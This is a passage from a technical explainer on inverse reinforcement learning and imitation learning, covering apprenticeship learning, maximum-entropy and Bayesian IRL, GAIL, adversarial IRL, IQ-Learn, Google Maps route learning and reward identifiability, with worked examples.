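1. Estimate μ_E from the recordings, choose any policy to start with, and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats the best policy found so far by the largest margin t.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · φ, add its feature expectations to the collection, and go back to step 2.

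Step 2 is the same calculation as in a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the widest gap between two sets of points. Here the two sets are the demonstrator's features and the features of all the learner's policies.

For example, a driver might spend 60% of the time in the right lane and 40% in the left. The learner starts with a policy that always keeps left. The weights that best separate the driver from this policy reward the right lane and penalise the left, and the best policy under those weights always keeps right. No weights can now make the driver better than both policies, so the algorithm stops. To match the driver's features, the learner picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each trip, choosing the right lane with probability 0.6. Its average time in each lane then matches the driver's exactly, but it never changes lane during a trip, which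 the driver presumably did quite often. If lane changes matter to the driver, the features have to include them.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm always stops, and that

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · ln(2k/δ)

recordings are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ. With 15 features, a discount factor of 0.99, an allowed loss equal to 10% of the largest possible value, and a 5% chance of failure, the formula asks for about 19,000 recordings. In practice far fewer can be enough. On a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, the algorithm approached the demonstrator's performance after a few trajectories, while three simple copying methods needed many more or never got there.

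In their driving experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car in five styles, making a single two-minute recording of each. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. The 15 features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers picked one of the resulting policies by inspection.

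| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learner | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

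The last two drivers spent the same share of time in collision, but only one was trying to hit cars, and the learned weights reflect this difference. For the driver who ignored traffic, the weight on collisions is close to zero and the weight on the middle lane is 0.81, so the preference for the middle lane is enough to explain the crashes. The theory guarantees nothing about the weights, though, and the learner's behaviour did not always closely match the driver's. The driver who tried to hit cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learner spent 32%. There was no true reward to score the policies against, so the researchers could judge only that each policy looked like the driving style it was learned from.

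*Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) replaces the alternation with one linear programme. The method ran up to 100 times faster in the paper's tests and returns a single policy instead of a mixture.

### Maximum entropy

Many policies and mixtures of policies can have the same average features, so matching the demonstrator's features doesn't single out one of them. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) consider the probability distributions over whole paths that match those features and choose the most uncertain one, as measured by the entropy, −Σ p log p.

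The form of that distribution follows from a little calculus. Write f_i for the total features along path i, p_i for its probability, and f̃ for the demonstrator's average. To maximise the entropy subject to Σ p_i f_i = f̃ and Σ p_i = 1, attach a multiplier to each constraint (θ for the features, c for the total) and set the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero:

−log p_i − 1 + θ · f_i + c = 0, so p_i = exp(θ · f_i) / Z,

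where Z adds up exp(θ · f) over all paths. The multipliers θ act as reward weights, since θ · f_i is the total reward of path i. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e ≈ 2.72 times as probable. A mistake is therefore unlikely rather than impossible, and one wrong press on the lock no longer rules out the right reward.

To fit θ, the learner maximises the average log-probability of the recorded paths, which is θ · f̃ − log Z. The derivative of log Z is the average of the features under the model, so the gradient is

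f̃ − Σ_i p_i f_i,

the observed features minus the expected ones. The learner raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more often than the model predicts. When the dynamics are deterministic, this search has no false peaks to get stuck on.

Suppose a driver makes the same trip ten times and takes route A seven times, route B twice and route C once. Give each route its own feature, so that the weights are simply the routes' rewards. With all rewards at zero, the model predicts one third for each route, and the gradient is 0.7 − 0.333 = 0.367 for A, −0.133 for B and −0.233 for C. A step of that size changes the predictions to 46%, 28% and 25%. The steps continue until the model predicts 70%, 20% and 10%, at which point

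R_A − R_B = ln(0.7/0.2) = ln 3.5 = 1.25

R_A − R_C = ln(0.7/0.1) = ln 7 = 1.95.

The data determine only these differences between rewards, because adding the same number to all three rewards doesn't change the predicted choices. A method that required every recorded choice to be optimal would have had to assign the three routes equal rewards.

Features let the learner predict choices that involve a new route. Suppose B takes five minutes longer than A and has the same number of turns, while C takes three minutes longer than A and has four more turns. The reward gap of 1.25 between A and B implies a penalty of 0.25 per minute. C's extra three minutes therefore account for 0.75 of its 1.95 gap, and the remaining 1.2 implies a penalty of 0.3 per turn. This driver would accept about 1.2 extra minutes to avoid a turn. Given a choice between A and a new route that takes two minutes longer with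 no extra turns, the model would predict that the driver takes A 62% of the time.

A road network has too many paths to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the destination, calculating for each road segment the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from there. The ratio of these sums gives the probability of each turn. A forward pass then calculates how often the model expects to visit each segment, which is all that is needed to compute the gradient.

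They applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS recordings covered more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On 53.0% of 7,403 trips not used for training, the model's most probable route shared at least 90% of its length with the driver's. The figure was 43.1% for always predicting the fastest route and 46.6% for an earlier margin-based method.

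The closest competing model, which scored 50.8%, chooses one turn at a time, with probability proportional to the exponential of the best value available after that turn. The two models differ where routes branch unevenly. If one turn leads to a single route and the other to two, all with the same reward, the path model gives each route a probability of one third, while the turn-by-turn model gives the single route 50% and the other two 25% each. The turn-by-turn probabilities can change when the same roads are travelled in reverse.

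### Random dynamics

An action's outcome can depend partly on chance, as when a driver chooses a road but not the traffic on it. The 2008 method handles this with an approximation that multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of the outcome. Suppose road 1 always has a reward of 0, while road 2 has a reward of 2 or −2 with equal probability, so both average 0. The approximation gives road 1 a weight of 1 and road 2 a weight of ½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76, so it predicts that the driver will take road 2 in 79% of trips. In effect, it treats good luck as something the driver can choose. If the driver took each road half the time, the method would wrongly infer that road 2's average reward is 1.32 lower than road 1's.

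Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace a related problem to the entropy itself. The entropy of a whole trajectory is the sum of two parts, the uncertainty in the agent's choices and the uncertainty in what the world does next. Maximising the sum favours actions with unpredictable outcomes, just because they are unpredictable. *Causal entropy* keeps only the first part, so at each step it counts the randomness of the action given what the agent knows at that moment. The resulting policy is

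π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ), with

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ] and V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a).

This is the Bellman equation with a softened maximum. The average over chance outcomes now comes before the exponential, so both roads have a Q-value of 0 and the driver takes each half the time. With deterministic dynamics there is no second part to remove, so the two methods give the same result. The gradient is still the observed features minus the expected features, and a neural network can replace the weighted sum of features as the reward.

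### Keeping several rewards in play

All the methods so far return one reward function, however thin the evidence. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for every reward function under consideration:

P(R | recordings) ∝ P(recordings | R) · P(R).

The prior P(R) is the designer's belief about the reward function R before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour given R, requires a model of how the controller chooses actions. Ramachandran and Amir modelled each action separately, with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's optimal Q-value under R.

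Suppose two hypotheses about the driver with three routes are equally likely at first. Under one, the rewards have the gaps calculated above, and under the other, the driver doesn't care which route they take. One trip on route A raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 68%, and all ten trips raise it to 95%. An agent that tracks this probability can ask a question or wait for more evidence at 68% before it acts. However, the probabilities are only as accurate as the behavioural model, and a driver with a consistent bias could make the agent confident of the wrong reward.

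The main obstacle to Bayesian IRL is computation, because every candidate reward needs its own Q-values. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments, such as small tasks with discrete states. One variant reduces the computation by searching only for the most probable reward, but it loses most of the information about uncertainty.

### A planning problem in every loop

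Maximum-entropy methods have the same problem to a lesser degree. To calculate the expected features, the learner must work out how an agent would behave under the current reward, and repeat this each time the reward changes. If each run of reinforcement learning takes an hour and the reward needs 1,000 adjustments, training takes about six weeks. The backward pass also requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states, which rules out most robots.

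Sampling avoids the full calculation. The learner collects trajectories with some policy q and weights each trajectory τ in proportion to exp(R(τ))/q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability that q takes it. Suppose q picks each of the three routes equally often and their current rewards are 0, −1.25 and −1.95. The weights are then in the ratio of about 1 : 0.29 : 0.14, which scales to the 70%, 20% and 10% that the model requires. When the same dynamics produce every trajectory, the transition probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so the learner doesn't have to know them.

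The estimate is poor if q rarely visits the trajectories that contribute most to the total. A policy that never took route A would leave out 70% of it. Sampling methods therefore train q alongside the reward, running a few reinforcement-learning updates per loop instead of solving for the policy completely. Gleave and Toyer name Guided Cost Learning and Adversarial IRL as methods that have scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements. Adversarial IRL trains its reward as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's.

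### Route suggestions in Google Maps

Road networks have known dynamics, so exact planning is possible even at a very large scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward function for a network of 200 million states, trained on 110 million trips. The reward for each road segment can be calculated once and stored, and an ordinary route-finding program can then use it for any trip. A policy trained to copy drivers' turns would need an answer for every pair of road segment and destination, because which turn to take depends on the destination.

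The researchers reduced the computation needed for planning by combining two models of the driver. For the first H steps, their method considers all possible continuations, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Beyond that, it assumes the driver follows the single best route, which a fast shortest-path algorithm can find. With H = 10, training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy throughout, and the routes were slightly better. Merging and splitting segments to compress the map made training another 2.7 times faster. The final model still took 1.4 years of GPU time to train.

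Each model's score was the percentage of later trips on which its best route exactly matched the driver's. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% with Google's hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with the learned reward function, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine test areas, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of about 24%.

Most of the gain came from a richer reward function, and less from the choice of IRL method. In the driving tests in the same nine areas, the new method scored 45.5% with a weighted sum of road features and 50.3% with a neural network and a separate adjustable reward for every road segment. With that larger reward function, maximum-entropy IRL scored 50.1% and a form of Bayesian IRL scored 49.9%.

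The match rate measures agreement with what drivers did, which may differ from what they would have preferred. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so many drivers were presumably following a route that Google had suggested. Some of the inferred rewards compensate for errors in the map data rather than reflect preferences. On one road in Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked the best route as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers went through anyway, so training gave the gated segment a large positive reward.

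## How imitation and reward inference are related

Researchers usually judge an inferred reward by optimising it and comparing the resulting behaviour with the demonstrator's, as Google did with drivers' routes. Cloning trains an agent to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour without inferring a reward. Whether inferring a reward first improves on cloning depends on what the designer adds to the recordings.

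### Matching how often the demonstrator does what

A policy's *occupancy measure* is how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s)

In a lock with two cells and γ = 0.9, a flawless policy presses the correct button in cell 1, then in cell 2, and then stays in the open state permanently. Its occupancy measure ρ is 1 for the first press, 0.9 for the second and 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 for the open state. Its value is R₁ + 0.9 R₂ + 8.1 R_open for any choice of the three rewards. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value under every reward function. Dividing ρ(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s recovers the policy's action probabilities, so policies that differ in a state they visit have different occupancy measures.

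Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write maximum-causal-entropy IRL as a game over this quantity. One player chooses a reward function r, the other chooses a policy π, and the score is

G(r, π) = Σ r(s, a) · [ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)] − H(π),

where ρ_E belongs to the demonstrator and H(π) is the policy's causal entropy, the discounted sum of −log π(a | s). The reward player wants a high score, and gets it by rewarding whatever the demonstrator does more often than the learner. The policy player wants a low score, and gets it by collecting reward while acting as randomly as possible.

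Suppose the reward player may choose any numbers. It can then increase the score without limit by giving a large positive reward to an action the learner takes less often than the demonstrator, or a large negative reward to one the learner takes more often. The policy player can only prevent this by making ρ_π equal to ρ_E everywhere. Ho and Ermon prove that the order of moves doesn't matter, so inferring the reward first and optimising it afterwards leads to the same policy. The rewards act as multipliers, like θ in the maximum-entropy derivation, but with one for every state-action pair instead of one for every feature.

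Limiting the rewards that the reward player can choose loosens the required match between the two occupancy measures. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm allows only weighted sums of features, so only the feature expectations have to match. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) covers other cases. If rewards must stay within a fixed range, the policy player minimises the total variation distance, which is the share of visits that would have to move to make the occupancy measures equal. If similar states and actions must have similar rewards, the distance it minimises also depends on how far the visits would have to move.

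### Why the learner does not overtake the demonstrator

In the Arbital essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as this kind of game. Hugh demonstrates the task. Eva looks for a classifier that separates Hugh's behavior from that of every policy Arthur has tried, and Arthur looks for a policy whose behavior the classifier classifies as Hugh's. Abbeel and Ng call the classifier a reward function, and Christiano considers both names reasonable.

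Eva has to train against all of Arthur's policies because otherwise the two could keep repeating the same rewards and policies. In the example with two lanes, Arthur's first policy keeps left and his second keeps right. If Eva forgot the first policy, she would reward the left lane, and Arthur would return to that policy.

Christiano points out that the method never performs better than the demonstrator and reproduces every quirk that a linear function of the features can measure. The objective treats an improvement like any other difference from the demonstrator. If a driver spends 6% of the time in collisions and Arthur never collides, Eva can tell them apart by giving collisions a positive weight, and Arthur then has to collide more.

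A designer who knows which differences are improvements can remove this limit. Ho and Ermon also describe a version by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire in which the features are costs and no weight may be negative. If collisions are one of the costs, no allowed reward function can give a higher reward for them. A learner that collides less often than the driver and is no worse on the other costs then does better than the driver under every allowed reward function.

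Matching the demonstrator can also go wrong if the learner is less capable. In Christiano's example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. A classifier can then use the stars to tell the two apart, so the learner trains to get stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the person's score. Christiano suggests that the person inspect the classifier and stop collecting stars.

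### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Exact matching is useless with a real recording. In a large task, most state-action pairs never occur in the recording, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), therefore charges the reward player a penalty. Rewards must be positive, and the penalty is the average of

r − log(1 − e⁻ʳ)

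over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. Subtracting it from the reward difference E_E[r] − E_π[r] leaves

E_E[ log(1 − e⁻ʳ) ] − E_π[ r ],

where E_E and E_π are averages over the demonstrator's and the learner's pairs. Raising the reward on the demonstrator's pairs still helps the reward player, but less and less, because log(1 − e⁻ʳ) levels off at zero. Now write r as −log D, with D between 0 and 1. The whole game becomes

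min over π, max over D of E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_E[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π),

where λ sets the strength of the entropy bonus. Apart from that bonus, this is the objective of a generative adversarial network, a method for producing realistic images. D is a classifier, or *discriminator*, that estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). Suppose the driver from the last section takes routes A, B and C in 70%, 20% and 10% of trips, while the learner takes each in a third. D is then 0.32 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.77 for C, which gives rewards of 1.13, 0.47 and 0.26, so the learner shifts towards A. Once it matches the driver, D is one half for every route and all three rewards are 0.69. With the best discriminator, the objective is a constant plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures,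 which is zero only if they are equal.

In practice, the discriminator and the policy are both neural networks. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator to distinguish these pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. Improve the policy a little by reinforcement learning, with −log D as the reward.

For step 3, Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which, like PPO, limits how much one update can change the policy. Like the sampling methods for maximum-entropy IRL, GAIL never solves a complete reinforcement-learning problem between reward updates.

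Occupancy matching also deals with compounding error. Unlike the log loss, a discriminator can distinguish between two equally accurate policies when only one recovers from its mistakes, because the other spends much of its time in states that the demonstrator never visits. Like DAgger, GAIL trains on the states the learner reaches, but it doesn't need anyone to label them.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies trained with TRPO. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs.

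| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher (arm with two joints) | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
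| Reacher (arm with two joints) | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL's advantage over cloning was largest with few demonstrations, and on the hopper it had almost disappeared with 25 demonstrations. On the reaching task, cloning did better with four demonstrations, and GAIL scored below random actions, which got −43.2. Compounding error may matter less on that task because an arm that misses its target slightly doesn't fall over.

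GAIL needed 25 million steps of practice in the environment on the hopper and 75 million on the humanoid, while cloning needed none. Ho and Ermon say TRPO needed a comparable number to train the demonstrators from the true reward. A real robot that acted 20 times per second would need about two weeks to take 25 million steps.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

GAIL's discriminator is no use as a reward once training has succeeded, because it gives every action the same score. Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, builds the policy into the discriminator so that a reward remains:

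D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [ exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) ]

Here D is the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator, and f is the learned reward. The policy trains on log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s), the reward plus an entropy bonus. When learner and demonstrator match, D is one half, so exp f must equal π_E(a | s), the demonstrator's probability of the action. The learned reward is then

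f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s).

For the driver with three routes, this gives −0.36 for A, −1.61 for B and −2.30 for C. A is 1.25 above B and 1.95 above C, the same gaps that maximum-entropy IRL produced from the same ten trips.

This reward is available for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, even a foolish one. Take such a policy π_E, set r(s, a) = log π_E(a | s), and let an agent with policy π maximise reward plus entropy. Its total is

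E_π Σ_t γᵗ [ log π_E(a_t | s_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ].

*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that, in each state, the average of the bracket over the agent's actions is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to π_E. A KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are equal. The total is therefore at most zero, and the agent reaches zero only by acting exactly like π_E in every state it visits. So π_E is the optimal entropy-regularised policy when the reward is log π_E.

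Maximum-likelihood IRL looks for the reward whose entropy-regularised optimal policy makes the recorded actions most probable. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) describes this as a two-level problem, with an outer search over rewards and an inner reinforcement-learning problem that turns each reward into a policy. If the rewards are unrestricted, the inner problem can return any policy that gives every action positive probability. The outer search then chooses the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, which is behaviour cloning with the log loss.

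Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for the two-player game. If the allowed rewards are the logarithms of a set of policies, the game is equivalent to cloning within that set, even with a finite number of recordings. For other reward classes, the game is equivalent to maximum-likelihood IRL if the data are unlimited or the dynamics are deterministic. With limited data, random dynamics add an error term because the recorded transitions differ by chance from their averages.

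The proof for log π_E does not use the dynamics, so maximising this reward plus entropy reproduces the demonstrator's policy even after the dynamics change. Suppose a demonstrator presses the correct button in each cell of the 20-cell lock with probability 0.99. The log-policy reward is −0.01 for that button and −4.6 for the other one. If someone changes the combination, an agent that optimises this inferred reward plus entropy perfectly will still press the old buttons 99% of the time, just as a direct copy of the demonstrator would.

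### Doing without the inner loop

IQ-Learn, the method of Garg and colleagues, replaces both players with one Q-function. As in maximum-causal-entropy IRL, the policy is exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) ), where V(s) is log Σ_a exp Q(s, a). Together with the dynamics, Q also determines the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

A learner that adjusts Q therefore changes the reward and its optimal policy together, so it has no inner problem to solve. Garg and colleagues prove that the game becomes a single maximisation over Q with no local maxima below the global one, at least when Q can be any function. With continuous actions, the sum over actions is impractical to compute, so they train a separate policy to approximate the formula.

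When the learner has only recordings, one form of IQ-Learn minimises the following for each recorded step, where α sets the strength of the squared term:

−[ Q(s, a) − V(s) ] + (1/4α) · [ Q(s, a) − γV(s′) ]²

The first part is −log π(a | s), the ordinary cloning loss. The squared part penalizes large rewards on the recorded steps. It depends on the next state, s′, so this loss uses information about the dynamics that cloning does not use.

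IQ-Learn matched the demonstrator on one small control task using one recorded trajectory and no practice. With practice and one demonstration, it scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, where the demonstrator scored 5,313 and GAIL scored 233. The rewards it inferred for the hopper had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. But Garg and colleagues warn that the inferred rewards depend on the dynamics, so they can't simply be reused in a different environment.

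Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use the log-policy result to recover a reward. They clone the demonstrator and take the logarithm of the cloned policy as a first reward. Then, among all rewards with the same optimal policy, they choose the one with the smallest mean square over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. This last step requires the dynamics, which they estimate from the recorded transitions, but no reinforcement learning. They prove that the step does not amplify the cloning error when the dynamics are exact. The method produces a reward with little computation, but its policy is still the cloned one.

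### When reward inference beats cloning

If IRL does better than cloning, the extra information must come from a restriction on the reward, from knowledge of the dynamics or from further interaction with the task. For example, if a demonstrator on a grid of 10,000 cells walks 150 steps to a goal and stops, cloning has data for at most 150 cells. If the designer knows the map and assumes that the reward is 1 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, the recording identifies that cell, and a planner can find a route to it from any cell on the grid. The planner can also cope with walls that have moved. However, if the demonstrator also meant to pass a shop on the way, this reward class can't represent that goal, and the planner will skip the shop.

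Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate how much such a restriction reduces the number of demonstrations needed. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the learner can solve the task for any such reward. If the demonstrator is optimal for one of these rewards and the dynamics are deterministic, their bound on the KL divergence between the demonstrator's and learner's trajectories is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier bounds for IRL shrank in proportion to 1/√n. Ten times as many demonstrations reduce the new bound by a factor of 10 and the earlier ones by a factor of about 3.2. A matching lower bound shows that no method can estimate the reward weights at a faster rate in this setting.

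Cloning achieves the same d/n rate if the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy is, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of d features. So IRL has no general advantage in the number of demonstrations it needs. It is better when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated, as with drivers who weigh time against turns but need a different turn for every destination. Cloning is better when the policy is simple and no reward in the class explains it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add that IRL has an advantage when the true reward is in the class, because the game then directly limits how much reward the learner loses, even if its behaviour differs from the demonstrator's in ways that no reward in the class measures. These results are purely theoretical, and with random dynamics the upper and lower bounds may no longer match.

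Fu and colleagues tested the case of changed dynamics. They required the learned reward to depend only on the state, and gave the discriminator a second function h to account for everything else:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

On the lock, pressing the correct button in cell 5 is good because cell 6 is closer to the end. The function h can represent the benefit of being closer, so g only has to represent the reward for opening the lock. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the states are sufficiently connected.

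In one experiment, the learner saw demonstrations in a maze where the path to the goal went left around a wall. The researchers then moved the wall so that the path went right. A new agent consistently reached the goal only when trained on the state-only reward from adversarial IRL. The other learned rewards, and the policy copied by GAIL, favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of its two front legs after the demonstrations. An agent trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's copied policy, which did not move forwards. The comparison with GAIL is a little uneven because the agent with the reward could practise with its damaged body and the copied policy could not, though allowing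 such retraining is much of the point of having a reward.

The advantage disappeared when nothing changed. With 50 demonstrations, adversarial IRL with an unrestricted reward scored 1,239 on the undamaged four-legged robot, and GAIL scored 1,359. On the half-cheetah, adversarial IRL scored 1,840 and GAIL scored 1,643. Making the reward depend only on the state lowered adversarial IRL's half-cheetah score to 892, so this restriction can hurt performance when nothing changes, even though it helps after a change.

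There is less evidence on new start states alone. Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn was robust when the learner started from different states than the demonstrator, and that it generalised well to goals that were not in the demonstrations.

### Fitting the recordings and fitting the task

A reward can fit the recordings well and still be wrong for the task. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a task by the set of policies that are acceptable. A reward is *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. Suppose a demonstrator picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. A reward of 1 for picking up the key fits the recordings, because the demonstrator is optimal under it. An agent that picks up the key and then stands still earns just as much, so the reward is not task-aligned.

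The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal under a task-aligned reward, only acceptable. IRL methods that search for the single best-fitting reward may therefore discard a reward that would have served the task better. Zhou and Li instead keep the whole set of rewards that fit to within a chosen tolerance. Their method, PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward), trains a policy π to minimise its worst shortfall over that set:

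min over π, max over r in the set of [ (best possible total under r) − (total of π under r) ]

A second policy, the antagonist, trains on the same reward to estimate the best possible total. In the example with the key, the set might contain the reward for the key and a reward for reaching the goal. Standing still with the key would have no shortfall under the first reward but a large shortfall under the second, so the learner has to do well under both rewards. Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy is acceptable if the set contains a task-aligned reward and some further conditions hold. One of these conditions is that some policy comes close to the best total under every reward in the set.

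In small grid worlds where the agent sees only a small area in front of it and the objects move between runs, PAGAR learned good policies from ten demonstrations with less practice than GAIL and a variant of GAIL. It kept its lead over the variant with a single demonstration. In another test, ten demonstrations came from one maze and the learner trained in three others, two with more walls and one with four rooms. PAGAR outperformed GAIL, its variant and IQ-Learn in these new mazes. On tasks with continuous movements where the learner could not practice, the gains over an existing method were smaller. The score rose from 81 to 93 on the half-cheetah and stayed at 108 on a two-legged walker.

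The tolerance is the weak point. If it is too tight, the set may contain no task-aligned reward, and if it is too loose, no policy can do well under every reward in the set. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it based on how well the learned policy does. Someone then has to judge whether the policy is acceptable, which requires more information than the demonstrations provide.

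## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

More recordings give a learner a better estimate of how the demonstrator behaves, but they can still leave its reward function undetermined. Suppose the learner has unlimited recordings and knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities in every state. Suppose it also knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the correct behavioural model, which is the rule that turns the demonstrator's reward function into a policy. Many reward functions still fit the behaviour. This is called *partial identifiability*.

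Many reward functions fit the same behaviour because a policy contains fewer independent numbers than a reward function. A task with n states and k actions has nk rewards, one for each action in each state. The policy has k probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so it supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. On the 20-cell lock, the learner would have to work out 40 rewards from 20 numbers.

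### Three changes that behaviour can hide

Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy is best, so a learner cannot detect *positive scaling* from the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator. Under maximum causal entropy, the learner can detect scaling if it knows how heavily the demonstrator weights entropy. For the driver with three routes, a reward gap of 1.25 made route A 3.5 times as likely as route B. Doubling the gap would make route A about 12 times as likely.

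*Potential shaping* adds a discounted difference between two states to the reward for moving from one to the other:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ can be any function of the state. The first step of a run adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the two terms with s₁ cancel. In an endless run everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. Every policy's value changes by the same amount. Adding a constant to all the rewards is a special case, with the same Φ in every state.

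On the lock with a discount factor of 0.9, let Φ be the value of each cell to a flawless agent. Φ is 1 in cell 20, 0.9 in cell 19 and so on, and 0 once the lock is open. Under the shaped reward, every correct press earns 0, including the one that opens the lock (1 + 0 − 1). A wrong press in cell 13 earns 0.9 × 0.135 − 0.478 = −0.36. Both reward functions rank all policies in the same order, even though the original gives a positive reward only for opening the lock and the shaped one gives a penalty only for wrong presses.

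Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics. If someone changed the lock's combination, the shaped reward would still have the same optimal policies as the original reward, because the penalty depends on where the agent goes, not which button it presses.

The third change alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose a bridge is open on half of a driver's trips. A reward of 4 for finding it open and 0 for finding it closed averages 2, so a driver who maximises average reward behaves the same as if the reward were 2 either way. A transition that never happens can also be given any reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this change *S′-redistribution*, after the symbol for the next state. They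 prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

### Every compatible reward

For a demonstrator who maximises reward plus entropy, a single formula covers all the rewards that fit. Rearranging the maximum-causal-entropy equations for π and Q gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[ v(s′) ],

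with v in place of V. The learner knows the policy and the dynamics, but not the values. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), prove that v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function, and the demonstrator's policy is optimal for it. The n values of v are the n numbers that the count left open.

In one example, a task has two states, A and B, two actions, "stay" and "switch", and a discount factor of 0.9. From either state, the demonstrator chooses the action that leads to B with probability 0.8. The table shows two of the reward functions that fit this behaviour.

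| Choice of v | Switch in A | Stay in A | Stay in B | Switch in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 10 | −9.22 | −1.61 | 0.78 | 8.39 |

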